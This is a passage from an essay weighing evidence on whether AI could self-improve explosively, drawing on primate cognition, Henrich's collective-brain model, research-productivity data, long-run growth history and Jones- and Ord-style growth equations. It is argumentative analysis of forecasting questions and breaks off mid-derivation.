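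The physical tasks may also be too easy to detect the differences that matter. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that they did about as well as the apes. Even birds do well on such tests, as the title of *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* indicates. If monkeys, chimpanzees and toddlers all get similar scores, the tests may measure abilities that most clever animals share rather than those needed to design an engine.

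Researchers still disagree about where the social skills come from. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a recent hypothesis by Kliesch that traces them to the first year of life. A young chimpanzee can soon explore by itself, whereas a human baby is alert but can hardly move, so it spends months watching its caregivers, and the habit of learning from others persists. If Kliesch is right, part of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from how slowly babies develop the ability to move, which would fit Chollet's view.

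### The collective brain

Because people can copy skills from one another, knowledge and technique can build up over generations beyond what any one person could invent. This is called cumulative culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is a leading proponent of the idea that it makes a society work as a "collective brain". *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that an innovation doesn't need a particular innovator, just as a thought doesn't need a particular neuron. On this view, most big advances come from luck and from combining existing ideas.

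Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a simple model of how this might work. In each generation, *N* people try to copy the most skilled person in the group, perhaps the best maker of nets. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better through talent or luck. Let *α* be the amount by which the typical learner falls short, and *β* the spread of the results. With the bell-like curve that Henrich assumed, the group's average skill changes in each generation by

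−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

A large group is more likely to include a learner who surpasses the person being copied, and everyone in the next generation can then copy that learner. If *α* is seven times *β*, the group needs about 620 learners to keep its skill from declining. For a harder skill, with *α* eight times *β*, it needs about 1,670. A shrinking group can therefore keep its simple skills while slowly losing its difficult ones.

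Both sides can use this model. Because *N* appears only inside a logarithm, each doubling of the group adds the same small amount, so extra learners bring diminishing returns. But better copying helps directly, and computers copy files exactly. With *α* at zero, even a single learner who kept experimenting would improve in every generation. Applying a model of net-making to AI is a big extrapolation, but the result suggests that even if human power is collective, AI progress need not be slow, because software can avoid the copying losses that hold back human groups in the model.

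Henrich's example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By Henrich's account, the Tasmanians whom Europeans later met had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools gradually became rarer and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. The Tasmanians also seem to have given up warm fitted clothing and fishing, although it was cold and there were plenty of fish. Henrich proposed that the isolated population was too small to maintain the harder skills.

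*The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) rejects almost all of this. It counts 11 tools for the Tasmanians and between 10 and 16 for the three mainland or northern island groups with comparable records, so none of these groups had hundreds. The Tasmanians gave up bone points, which were easy to make by breaking a bone and rubbing the end on something rough, but they kept making bark canoes and woven baskets, which are much harder. In Henrich's model, they should have lost the harder skills first. Perhaps the Tasmanians stopped needing bone points, and they may have had little reason to fish when shellfish and seals were easy to get.

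Tasmania is only one case, and broader surveys give mixed results. Collard and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation for the complexity of a people's technology. The six on hunter-gatherers did not support population size, and most of them pointed instead to environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food. The two on farmers and herders did support it. One of these, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. One possible reason for the split is that the model requires people to learn from the best craftsman around, while hunter-gatherers often learn from their parents. These findings don't cast doubt on the idea that hunter-gatherers live by shared knowledge, but they make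 it hard to claim that larger populations always have better technology.

### What happens in the laboratory

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, compared reasoning with sharing directly. They had 300 students play a 45-minute computer game in which players combined simple materials into tools, used the tools to obtain logs, and carved the logs into totem poles. Some played alone. Others played in groups of six and could look up what the rest of their group had made and how. Derex and Boyd also ran bots that combined materials at random, either alone or with access to one another's discoveries. These were the average scores:

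| | Alone | In groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Random bots | 51 | 99 |
| Humans | 181 | 1,461 |

Sharing barely doubled the bots' score but raised the humans' eightfold. Reasoning multiplied a lone player's score by about 3.5 and a group's by about 15. If the two advantages had simply multiplied, human groups would have scored about 7 times as much as lone bots, but they scored 29 times as much. The exact ratio depends on the scoring, because players scored very little until they got their first log, which took at least eight inventions. Still, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that either brains or culture accounts for nearly all of human power. Each makes the other more valuable, because sharing lets people build on each other's good ideas and reasoning helps them see how.

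The groups of six also beat the best individual, which many groups fail to do. The best of the 60 lone players scored 1,250, and 70 percent of the players in groups of six scored at least that much. Nobody in the groups of three beat that score.

Larger groups don't always do better, though. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), 543 students made paper planes. In some chains, each student saw one plane from the previous "generation"; in others, each saw two or four. Over eight generations, the distance flown rose by 1.21 metres in the chains with one plane to study. It rose by 0.22 metres with two planes and fell by 0.23 metres with four, but neither change was statistically reliable. People who worked alone, making eight planes each, improved by 1.38 metres. The larger groups had better planes to copy at the start,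 but their members copied less accurately, perhaps because they couldn't keep so many designs in mind.

An earlier experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues found the opposite. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, people who learned skills such as tying complicated knots did much better over the generations when they could watch five predecessors instead of one. Fay and colleagues point out that those learners knew how well each predecessor had scored and could study only the best. The students in Fay's experiment had to look at every plane, good or bad. A bigger group seems to help when its members can find the best ideas and copy them accurately. An AI that could compare thousands of designs at once might benefit more from a large group than people do, but these experiments didn't test that.

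### Did humans cross a threshold?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for evidence about the value of better brains. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with only 19 percent. If additional thinking is worth little, natural selection should favor smaller brains and the saved energy should go elsewhere, for example to the immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that as the brain's "software" improved, additional brain tissue became more valuable.

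Yudkowsky adds that a fourfold increase in brain size, along with better software, was enough to get from something like an ape to a human. This counts against the theory that every step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. He acknowledges that little else can be concluded. The fossils don't reveal the size of the returns, which may have levelled off, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. Evolution also selects for surviving children rather than scientific discoveries, and he cites von Neumann, who had only one child, as an example of the difference.

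We also can't tell from the growth of the brain why additional thinking was useful. If our ancestors lived by skills they learned from one another, a bigger brain may have helped because there was more to learn. A study of orangutans makes this more plausible. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, though all the animals lived in zoos under similar conditions. Forss and colleagues suggest that a species with more chances to learn from others evolves better minds in general. In that case brains and culture have been improving each other, and the returns Yudkowsky describes are returns to brains that already had a culture to draw on.

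Yudkowsky also gives the best argument against his own view. Perhaps the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, and our ancestors crossed it through a modest change in the brain. Most of our lead over chimpanzees would then be a one-time gain. An AI whose brain surpassed ours by as much as ours surpasses a chimpanzee's would have no similar threshold to cross, so its lead over us might be much smaller.

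Tool counts give this argument some support. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, the chimpanzees of the Taï forest use 16 kinds of tool, and the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, use 39. The Hadza have the same kind of brain as the people who built Moon rockets, so almost all of the difference in technology between them came from accumulated knowledge and institutions.

But chimpanzees didn't build up anything comparable over the same period, and Yudkowsky doubts that they lacked only communication. He thinks they would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. He also suspects that humans are only just over the threshold. Printing seems to have brought enormous gains long after people began talking, and AIs that could copy complete skills to one another would go much further than print. There may also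 be other thresholds that we haven't crossed, such as the ability to rewrite one's own source code.

He concedes that the first step, from sharing nothing to sharing a little, might matter most. A thousand people who share a little of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but it doesn't follow that a thousand who share everything could outdo a hundred million who share a little.

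The threshold argument weakens one popular reason for expecting an explosion. We don't know how much of the gain from the last improvement in minds came from the start of cumulative culture, so we can't assume the next improvement will bring as large a gain. The argument is weaker as a case that AI must progress slowly. Printing shows that sharing knowledge better can bring large gains even when brains stay the same, and software shares knowledge very well.

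### Go without human teachers

Go directly tests whether a machine can do without accumulated human knowledge. Players have built up that knowledge over many centuries, and even great players learn from records and teachers. The first version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, also learned from records of human games. Less than two years later, DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules and had it play against itself. After three days it was far better than any human. Yudkowsky says that not even von Neumann could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the masters.

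This refutes the general claim that no single system can go far beyond what civilization has achieved through long effort. But a skeptic can reply, as with Deep Blue, that civilization built the machine using a great deal of human knowledge about chips and programming.

Go is also an unusually favourable case. Its rules are exact and complete, so a computer can simulate a game perfectly with very little computation and determine who won. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. Medicine has no complete set of rules from which a computer could simulate the results of a treatment. Much of what medical researchers learn from colleagues and journals is a record of what happened when people tried things. An AI without that record would have to repeat many of the trials, and could run them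 only as fast as living cells respond.

Yudkowsky sees no sharp boundary between narrow and general learners. Laplace's rule learns one kind of pattern, AlphaGo Zero learns a much richer kind, and a human learns a wider range still. He also points out that humanity had no outside teacher, so civilization must have taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play". That is true, but this self-play happened in the real world and took thousands of years. The example shows that a system can learn without a teacher, but not whether it can do so quickly without a perfect simulator.

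His better reply is that an AI can read what people have written. Developers train today's language models on vast amounts of human text, so the models depend on culture just as Chollet says people do. But a model takes in far more of it than any person could, and every copy of the model has all of it. Chollet's hairless ape in the jungle is therefore a poor comparison for a machine with access to most of the world's libraries. Needing culture would slow such a machine only to the extent that the culture is missing from the text.

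Published papers certainly leave out some of what researchers know. In one version of Derex and Boyd's game, players could see what others in their group had made but not how. They averaged 654 points, less than half of what fully informed groups scored, and none of them beat the best lone player. An AI that has read every published paper may be in a similar position if it knows the results but not the failed attempts and laboratory habits behind them. It would have to learn those by doing the work. That is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in Go and mathematics, where AI has recently had some of its greatest successes. AI research is only partly like this. A program can run and score thousands of small experiments by itself, but nobody can repeat the largest training runs millions of times.

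## How fast has civilization improved itself?

Chollet compares science to a self-improving AI. This comparison is a reason to expect slow AI progress only if science has progressed slowly. If civilization has been speeding up, the same comparison is a reason to expect AI to speed up too.

### Linear progress from growing effort

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) argued that science advances at a roughly constant pace even though its resources grow exponentially. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, and in the twentieth century it seems to have grown tenfold every 50 years. Yet he judged that physicists achieved no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years. Papers and patents have multiplied, but he thought their numbers measured only how many people work in a field.

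Chollet's explanation is that early researchers take the easy discoveries. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random amount of required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each spends up to 100 points of effort on the remaining discoveries with the highest total importance. On average, the first researcher collects 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that discovery gets exponentially harder and that growing resources cancel this out, which leaves linear progress.

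The simulation doesn't support that much. In an exponential decline, each researcher would get the same fraction of the previous one's total, so the third would score about 120. Nothing in the simulation makes the growth in resources exactly offset the growth in difficulty. It also assumes a finite stock of discoveries, and Chollet says that with an infinite stock, progress would be proportional to effort. He knows that new fields such as computer science add to the stock, but he assumes that finding them also takes exponentially more effort. He admits that he had no data, so in 2012 the claim of linear progress was mainly an informed impression.

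In a later podcast interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he cited Michael Nielsen's attempt to measure scientific progress. By Chollet's account, Nielsen took the major discoveries of the past century or so, asked experts how significant each one was, and looked at how much significance fell in each period. If scientific output were growing exponentially, this "temporal density of significance" should rise, because discoveries would come faster or matter more. Chollet says it is flat in physics, biology and medicine.

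The evidence comes from a survey that Nielsen and Patrick Collison published in 2018. They showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from the scientists' own fields and asked which was more important (Clancy, *Science is getting harder*). A physicist might have compared the Compton effect (which won in 1927) with giant magnetoresistance (2007). Collison and Nielsen then compared the decades by how often scientists preferred their discoveries. Their graph stops at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel Prize when they wrote (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Science is getting less bang for its buck*, 2018).

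The survey compares the typical prizewinning discovery of each decade, while Chollet's density of significance would add up the importance of all the major discoveries in a period. Each science gets one Nobel Prize a year, so even a tenfold rise in major discoveries would not produce more prizes. The winning discoveries might become more impressive, since the committees would have more to choose from, but perhaps only slightly.

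Clancy also reports that before the 1970s about 90 percent of awards went to papers from the previous twenty years, and that by 2015 the share was closer to half. Recent work may be less impressive, but the share would also fall if scientists were making prizeworthy discoveries faster than the committees could reward them, because a backlog of older work would build up.

### Chiang, Felten and the missing explosion

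Like Chollet, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang holds that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilization as a whole rather than in individuals, though this view doesn't specify how fast civilization improves. His 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", examines the idea that programs could keep designing better versions of themselves without end. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes the essay as part of Chiang's case that some of AI's alleged dangers are unwarranted. De Vries's critical reply, *Until Its Time Comes*, mostly accepts Chiang's view of where self-improvement happens.

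Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in a post for CITP, the university's technology policy center, that people who expect a singularity have to explain why it hasn't happened already. He promised to return to this question, but his next two posts were about measurement.

Self-improvement may take off only above some level of intelligence that no machine has reached. According to an article on Scroll.in, this tipping point must be at or above human intelligence. If it were lower, people could probably simulate a machine at that level today and use it to build a smarter one. But chip companies are already better at design than any one person, so anyone who expects an intelligence explosion has to name something that civilization has been unable to improve. The obvious candidates are the human brain and how fast people produce more researchers.

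Felten's own evidence for slow progress comes from chess. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score 64 percent, counting a draw as half a win. The ratings of the best programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, by about 50 points a year, while computers and algorithms improved exponentially. A likely reason is that the number of possible positions multiplies with every move a program looks ahead, so each doubling in speed lets it look only slightly further.

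The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper cites a similar finding by Thompson and colleagues (2022) that exponentially better hardware brought linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. This is good evidence that extra computing power has diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence about the returns from better methods, which a self-improving AI would also look for.

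Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo is really exponential improvement. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agrees that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year gains 500 in a decade, and should then take about 95 percent of the game points against its older self. Its rating rises steadily, but its strength, measured by the ratio of game points won to lost, grows about 18-fold every decade. Felten prefers Elo because chess officials chose it and divide players into classes of equal width on its scale. That is a sensible reason for chess, but there is no agreed scale for a civilization's abilities.

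### World output and recent science

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky says linear progress is an odd description of the past 10,000 years. Chollet also claimed that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky answers that a graph of world GDP refutes this "on almost any timescale".

However, GDP can grow without civilization getting better at solving problems. Twice as many farmers using the same methods grow about twice as much food. Crivello deals with this by using output per person, which has also risen steeply over the past 500 years. That still measures what people produce rather than what they understand, but the worry about AI is largely about what it could do, so output per person is probably a better guide than Nobel Prizes.

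Chollet wrote in 2017 that physics advanced about as much in 1950–2000 as in 1900–1950, and that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920. Yudkowsky says he broadly agrees, but he blames "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot", a problem he doesn't expect a single unified agent to have. He also mentions that every new scientist has to start learning from nothing, and that physicists may be running out of things to find.

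These explanations have different consequences for AI. An AI might avoid the bureaucracy, and its copies wouldn't need to go to school. But if physics is nearly complete, even a cleverer physicist won't discover much more. Yudkowsky replies that people are still far from using all the physics they already know, for example in biochemistry.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues provide the best-known data on the question in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They define research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produce that growth. They calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which adjusts for differences in researcher quality.

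The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. Over the same period, research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. The exact figure depends on which companies' spending is counted, but even the most cautious measure shows an eightfold fall.

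Bloom and colleagues find that in the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. They also find that productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the firms in their sample, which makes it hard to blame government bureaucracy for all of the decline. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) points out that farming research grew between 6- and 24-fold, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept rising by about 1 percent a year.

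All this supports Chollet's claim that progress has needed ever more effort. But the percentage growth rate stayed constant in these cases, which means that growth was exponential. Bloom and colleagues say that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For this reason, the economist Brad DeLong finds their result unsurprising. In *Must-Read* (2017), he asks why anyone would expect doubling a chip's density to be as easy as it was in 1970, now that chips are 32 million times as dense.

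Chips show how much the estimated rate of improvement depends on the measure used. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972. The table below assumes that this number doubled every two years and that research effort rose steadily at the rate Bloom and colleagues found.

| | 1972 | 1982 | 1992 | 2002 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings since 1972 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Transistors on a chip | 3,500 | 112,000 | 3.6 million | 115 million | 3.7 billion |
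| Research effort (1972 = 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 |

Progress looks linear, at five discoveries a decade, if we count each doubling in transistors as one discovery. It looks exponential if we count the transistors themselves, and faster than exponential if we count the patterns they can form. Each transistor can be on or off, so doubling the number of transistors squares the number of possible patterns, from 1,024 with ten transistors to about a million with twenty.

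Whether researchers have become more productive also depends on how progress is measured. Each unit of research effort produced about a fifteenth as many doublings in transistor count in 2012 as in 1972, which suggests that researchers became much less productive. But the last doubling added 1.8 billion transistors, while the first added only 3,500, so each researcher became tens of thousands of times more productive in terms of transistors added.

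Michael Webb, who co-wrote the productivity study, has defended its choice of measure. According to Slate Star Codex, he argues that a new material that makes transistors 5 percent smaller lets 5 percent more of them fit on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. Each discovery therefore increases the total by a percentage, so it is natural to compare percentage growth with the number of researchers. This is reasonable for chips. It also means that Chollet can call chip progress linear only if he counts discoveries, and that count doesn't measure how much each discovery lets people do.

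Steady improvement can have sudden effects. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten considers a program whose error rate falls exponentially. Suppose people make mistakes 5 percent of the time, and the program's error rate starts at 16 percent and halves every year. For two years nobody has a reason to use it. Over the next three years its error rate falls to 0.5 percent, and it delivers almost all the benefit it can ever bring. Measures of today's AI models differ in a similar way. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* contrasts an index of general capability, which rises in a shallow straight line, with a measure of task length, which curves upward.

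Some researchers dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed American firms over four decades and found that they get more patents per unit of research than they used to, but grow less once patents are taken into account. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, suggests that ideas may instead be "harder to sell".

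A larger workforce doesn't by itself explain more patents *per unit of research*, although Chollet dismisses patent counts as merely a measure of how many people a field employs. Firms could have started to patent smaller ideas, but *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), an earlier version of the study, found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents.

### The last ten thousand years

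Growth that looks steady over fifty years appears to speed up over ten thousand. Felten wrote in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the growth rate of the human population had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01 percent, then to 0.1 percent and then to 1 percent.

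The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. A population twice as large would then improve its technology twice as fast. He also assumed that, before modern times, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, because families grew until food was scarce again. These assumptions imply that the *rate* of population growth rises in proportion to the population.

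Kremer found that this was roughly true for most of the period from one million BC to the twentieth century. Such growth is hyperbolic. If a population takes 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250 and so on, it would become infinite within 2,000 years.

He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the regions that had started with more land and people had more advanced technology. Eurasia and Africa ranked first, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This fits his theory, but the comparison covers only a few regions, and archaeologists dispute how simple Tasmanian technology was.

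Slate Star Codex's *1960* describes an acceleration so regular that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian who extended the trend would each have predicted infinite growth around the early twenty-first century. But the trend broke around 1960. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in that decade and has since fallen by more than half, as people in richer countries have had fewer children. Output has grown roughly exponentially since about 1950.

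Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth with quick transitions between them. He estimates that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Farming therefore made growth about 250 times as fast, and industry made it about 67 times as fast again. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks.

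*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's forecast that such a transition will probably come in the next few centuries, take about a decade, and lead to a world economy that doubles every few months or faster. He thinks AI is the most likely cause. So although Hanson doubts that one small project could outgrow everyone else, he doesn't use civilization's past to predict that growth will stay slow.

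The essay objects that Hanson gives no rule for when a trend like this applies. Its example is a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York, where people would estimate the damage from what the bomb does, not from the usual length of economic transitions. A commenter replies that critics of the trend offer no other basis for estimating such rates. Both have a point. Two earlier transitions are very little to extrapolate from, but they show that the growth rate has changed greatly before.

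Poor early figures make it harder to tell whether Kremer's smooth acceleration or Hanson's sudden jumps better describes the growth. Published estimates of world population range from about 1 million to 10 million for 10,000 BC, and from about 170 million to 400 million for AD 1. Average growth between those dates could therefore have been between 0.03 and 0.06 percent a year. An average over ten thousand years also can't show whether growth rose gradually or jumped when farming spread.

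Estimates of early economic output add almost no information beyond population estimates, since economists mostly calculate them by multiplying the population by a guess at what a person needed to survive. A smooth curve through a few such points may reflect the assumptions behind them more than the history.

If growth accelerated smoothly, the acceleration was a normal result of people having more ideas as their numbers grew. If growth rose in jumps, long periods of steady growth are normal, and the important question is whether AI will cause another jump. In either case, civilization has not improved at a constant pace. The data are poor, but they are good enough to show that growth was far slower 10,000 years ago than it is today.

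*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* reconciles this with the decline in research productivity. Ideas get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them and put more effort into it. Over most of history the improvement has outweighed the difficulty, and the slowdown of the last 50 years is the exception.

### Has the explosion already begun?

Some writers accept that civilization is a self-improving intelligence and conclude that the intelligence explosion began long ago. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler argues that an explosion requires only an intelligent system that can change its own algorithm, not a machine that surpasses every human, as Good held. In Tyler's view, people and their machines together already form such a system.

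Tyler traces the process back to the first brains, which let animals try out actions in imagination. The largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian period, and Tyler quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. Tyler was writing before machines could program well, and expected them to take over programming one task at a time. People would review the machines' code less and less often, so human involvement would shrink gradually, without a sudden jump in progress.

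Crivello uses Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into one year. Life appears on 21 September, modern humans eight minutes before midnight on 31 December, farming 28 seconds before midnight and the industrial revolution in the last 0.6 seconds. The calendar is weak evidence of acceleration. People remember more about recent events and care more about them, so almost any list of milestones gets crowded towards the end. The calendar also combines biological evolution with technology, which improve in different ways. Crivello's figures for output per person are much better evidence.

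Tyler's view would answer Felten's question about why there hasn't been a singularity by saying that there has been one, but it started slowly. Tyler also agrees with Chollet that the self-improving system already exists and that AI will join it rather than start a new one. They disagree about the shape of the growth curve, which future growth could settle. Chollet will look right if the world economy is still doubling every 15 years in the middle of this century, and Tyler will if the doubling time has shrunk to five years and then to one.

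But we can't infer much about the next ten years from a process that began with the first brains, since it has included both millions of years of slow change and a few decades of very fast change. It also isn't an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because for nearly all of that time no machine was designing a better one.

### Researchers who don't have to be born

In Kremer's account, growth sped up because better technology fed more people and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop ended when richer people stopped having larger families. Since then, countries have added researchers mainly by moving a larger share of their people into research, which can't go on forever. AI could restart the loop if income from new technology paid for more chips to run more AI researchers. Crivello expects an intelligence explosion for this reason. He thinks the supply of able people limits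 progress, and that after one AI surpasses humans, its owners could switch on a million more.

Research effort had to double about every ten years to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two. If AI did the research, and a chip with twice as many transistors could run twice as many AI researchers, effort would double every two years instead, so progress should speed up. This assumes that factories, electricity and money also keep up, and that AI researchers are as useful as human ones.

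Growth has been steady in recent decades, but throughout that time people had to raise and educate every new researcher. The steady growth therefore doesn't show that self-improving systems without that limit must also grow gradually.

But it doesn't follow that growth would explode. History has no example of a research workforce that grew a hundredfold in a year while its laboratories stayed the same size. Bloom and colleagues note that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work, especially when their number rises suddenly. In one of their checks, they raise the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, so a hundred times as many people count as only 32 times as much research. Yudkowsky makes a similar allowance in the reply for MIRI. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster but their computers didn't, progress might be 50 times as fast.

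More researchers might also be the wrong remedy. As EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains, if Bloom and colleagues are right that each researcher achieves less than before, a huge supply of AI researchers is what the economy needs. If Fort and colleagues are right, firms already have plenty of ideas but struggle to turn them into growth. AI might help with that too, but it would have to do much more than research.

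## When does a self-improving system accelerate, and when does it stall?

Better chips help Intel design better chips, but this never turned into an explosion. In the passage Vinding quotes, Naam explains that faster computers let Intel's engineers run more detailed simulations, while their design software does a growing share of the work. But Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got bigger, as did Google's. Naam concludes that negative feedback loops tend to slow positive ones.

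A company's growth is a poor measure of this loop because it also depends on demand for chips. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, so the loop neither stalled nor sped up.

Yudkowsky had already offered an explanation in 2008, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He tests the strength of a feedback loop by imagining interference with it. Suppose Intel's engineers had to use computers from ten years earlier, or could use computers from ten years later without learning how they worked. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time of Moore's Law, which he put at 18 months, would become something like 19 months in the first case and 17 in the second. If so, the engineers need computers, but the speed of those computers has little effect on how fast they make progress. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a machine from 1998. Yudkowsky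 answered that Intel would link many old machines and pay the extra cost, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem.

Yudkowsky then imagines engineers who are themselves programs running on the chips they design, in a world where factories and instruments speed up along with them. The first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months and makes the engineers twice as fast, so the next takes nine months. After six doublings, they work 64 times as fast as at first. If they then got stuck for what felt to them like ten years, only eight weeks would pass outside. He doesn't think this will happen, and Hanson complained in the comments that the example leaves out what even the simplest standard growth models include. But the example does show that Intel is a weak precedent, because its chips gave the engineers better tools without making the engineers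 themselves any faster or more numerous.

Other skeptics would dispute the assumption that factories and instruments speed up too. Chollet compares improving a brain by itself to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which achieves nothing if the rest of the line can't keep up. Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI, replies that a capable AI might need little from the human economy. If it could design proteins to order, for example, it might build its own molecular machinery. That assumes a lot, since somebody still has to make the proteins and test whether they work.

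Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, calls the neglect of such steps "thinkism" in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and that nobody can hurry the metabolism of a cell. Simulations can run faster than reality only because they leave something out, so researchers still have to check them against the real thing. Kelly expects AI to speed up science considerably but not to bring instant discoveries. He expects the same for AI research, because inventing new kinds of mind also takes data, trial and error.

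AI research is a special case, however, because most of its experiments are computer programs, and a better algorithm can make the next training run finish sooner. Biologists have to wait for cells to divide no matter how good their ideas are. Kelly's argument is therefore much stronger for medicine than for AI software.

### The growth equation

Ord sets out the equation that most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from. If *A* is capability, then

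d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*.

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant *k* scales that speed, and the returns parameter *r* determines how strongly current capability affects it. When capability doubles, the speed stays the same if *r* is 0, rises 1.4-fold if *r* is 0.5, doubles if *r* is 1, and rises 2.8-fold if *r* is 1.5. In the table, capability starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year.

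| | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 1.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 (linear) | 2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| *r* = 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| *r* = 1 (exponential) | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| *r* = 1.5 | 4 | 400 | 40,000 |

With *r* at 1.5, capability becomes infinite after exactly two years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. The usual view is that the equation would stop fitting at some point, possibly after a very large rise in capability. Early growth reveals little about later growth, since after one year the fastest system in the table is only twice as capable as the slowest.

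Chollet's linear progress corresponds to an *r* of 0, which means that becoming more capable does nothing to speed up further progress. Felten's proposal, in a post for CITP, is only slightly less pessimistic. He supposes that the speed of improvement rises with the logarithm of intelligence, as the history of chess programs might suggest. Intelligence then grows over time *T* like *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear. Felten finds this plausible for machine design but says that we can't know.

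### Why the same ideas can give slow or explosive growth

A value for *r* has to come from somewhere, and Ord takes it from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If *λ* is 0.8, twice as many researchers get 1.74 times as much done. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5 and the number of researchers never changes, *r* is 1 − *β*, or 0.5, and growth keeps slowing in percentage terms. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially only because the number of researchers has too, which fits what Bloom and colleagues found for chips.

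Now let AI do the research. If *A* measures efficiency, so that doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, the workforce is *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the amount of computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*) = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

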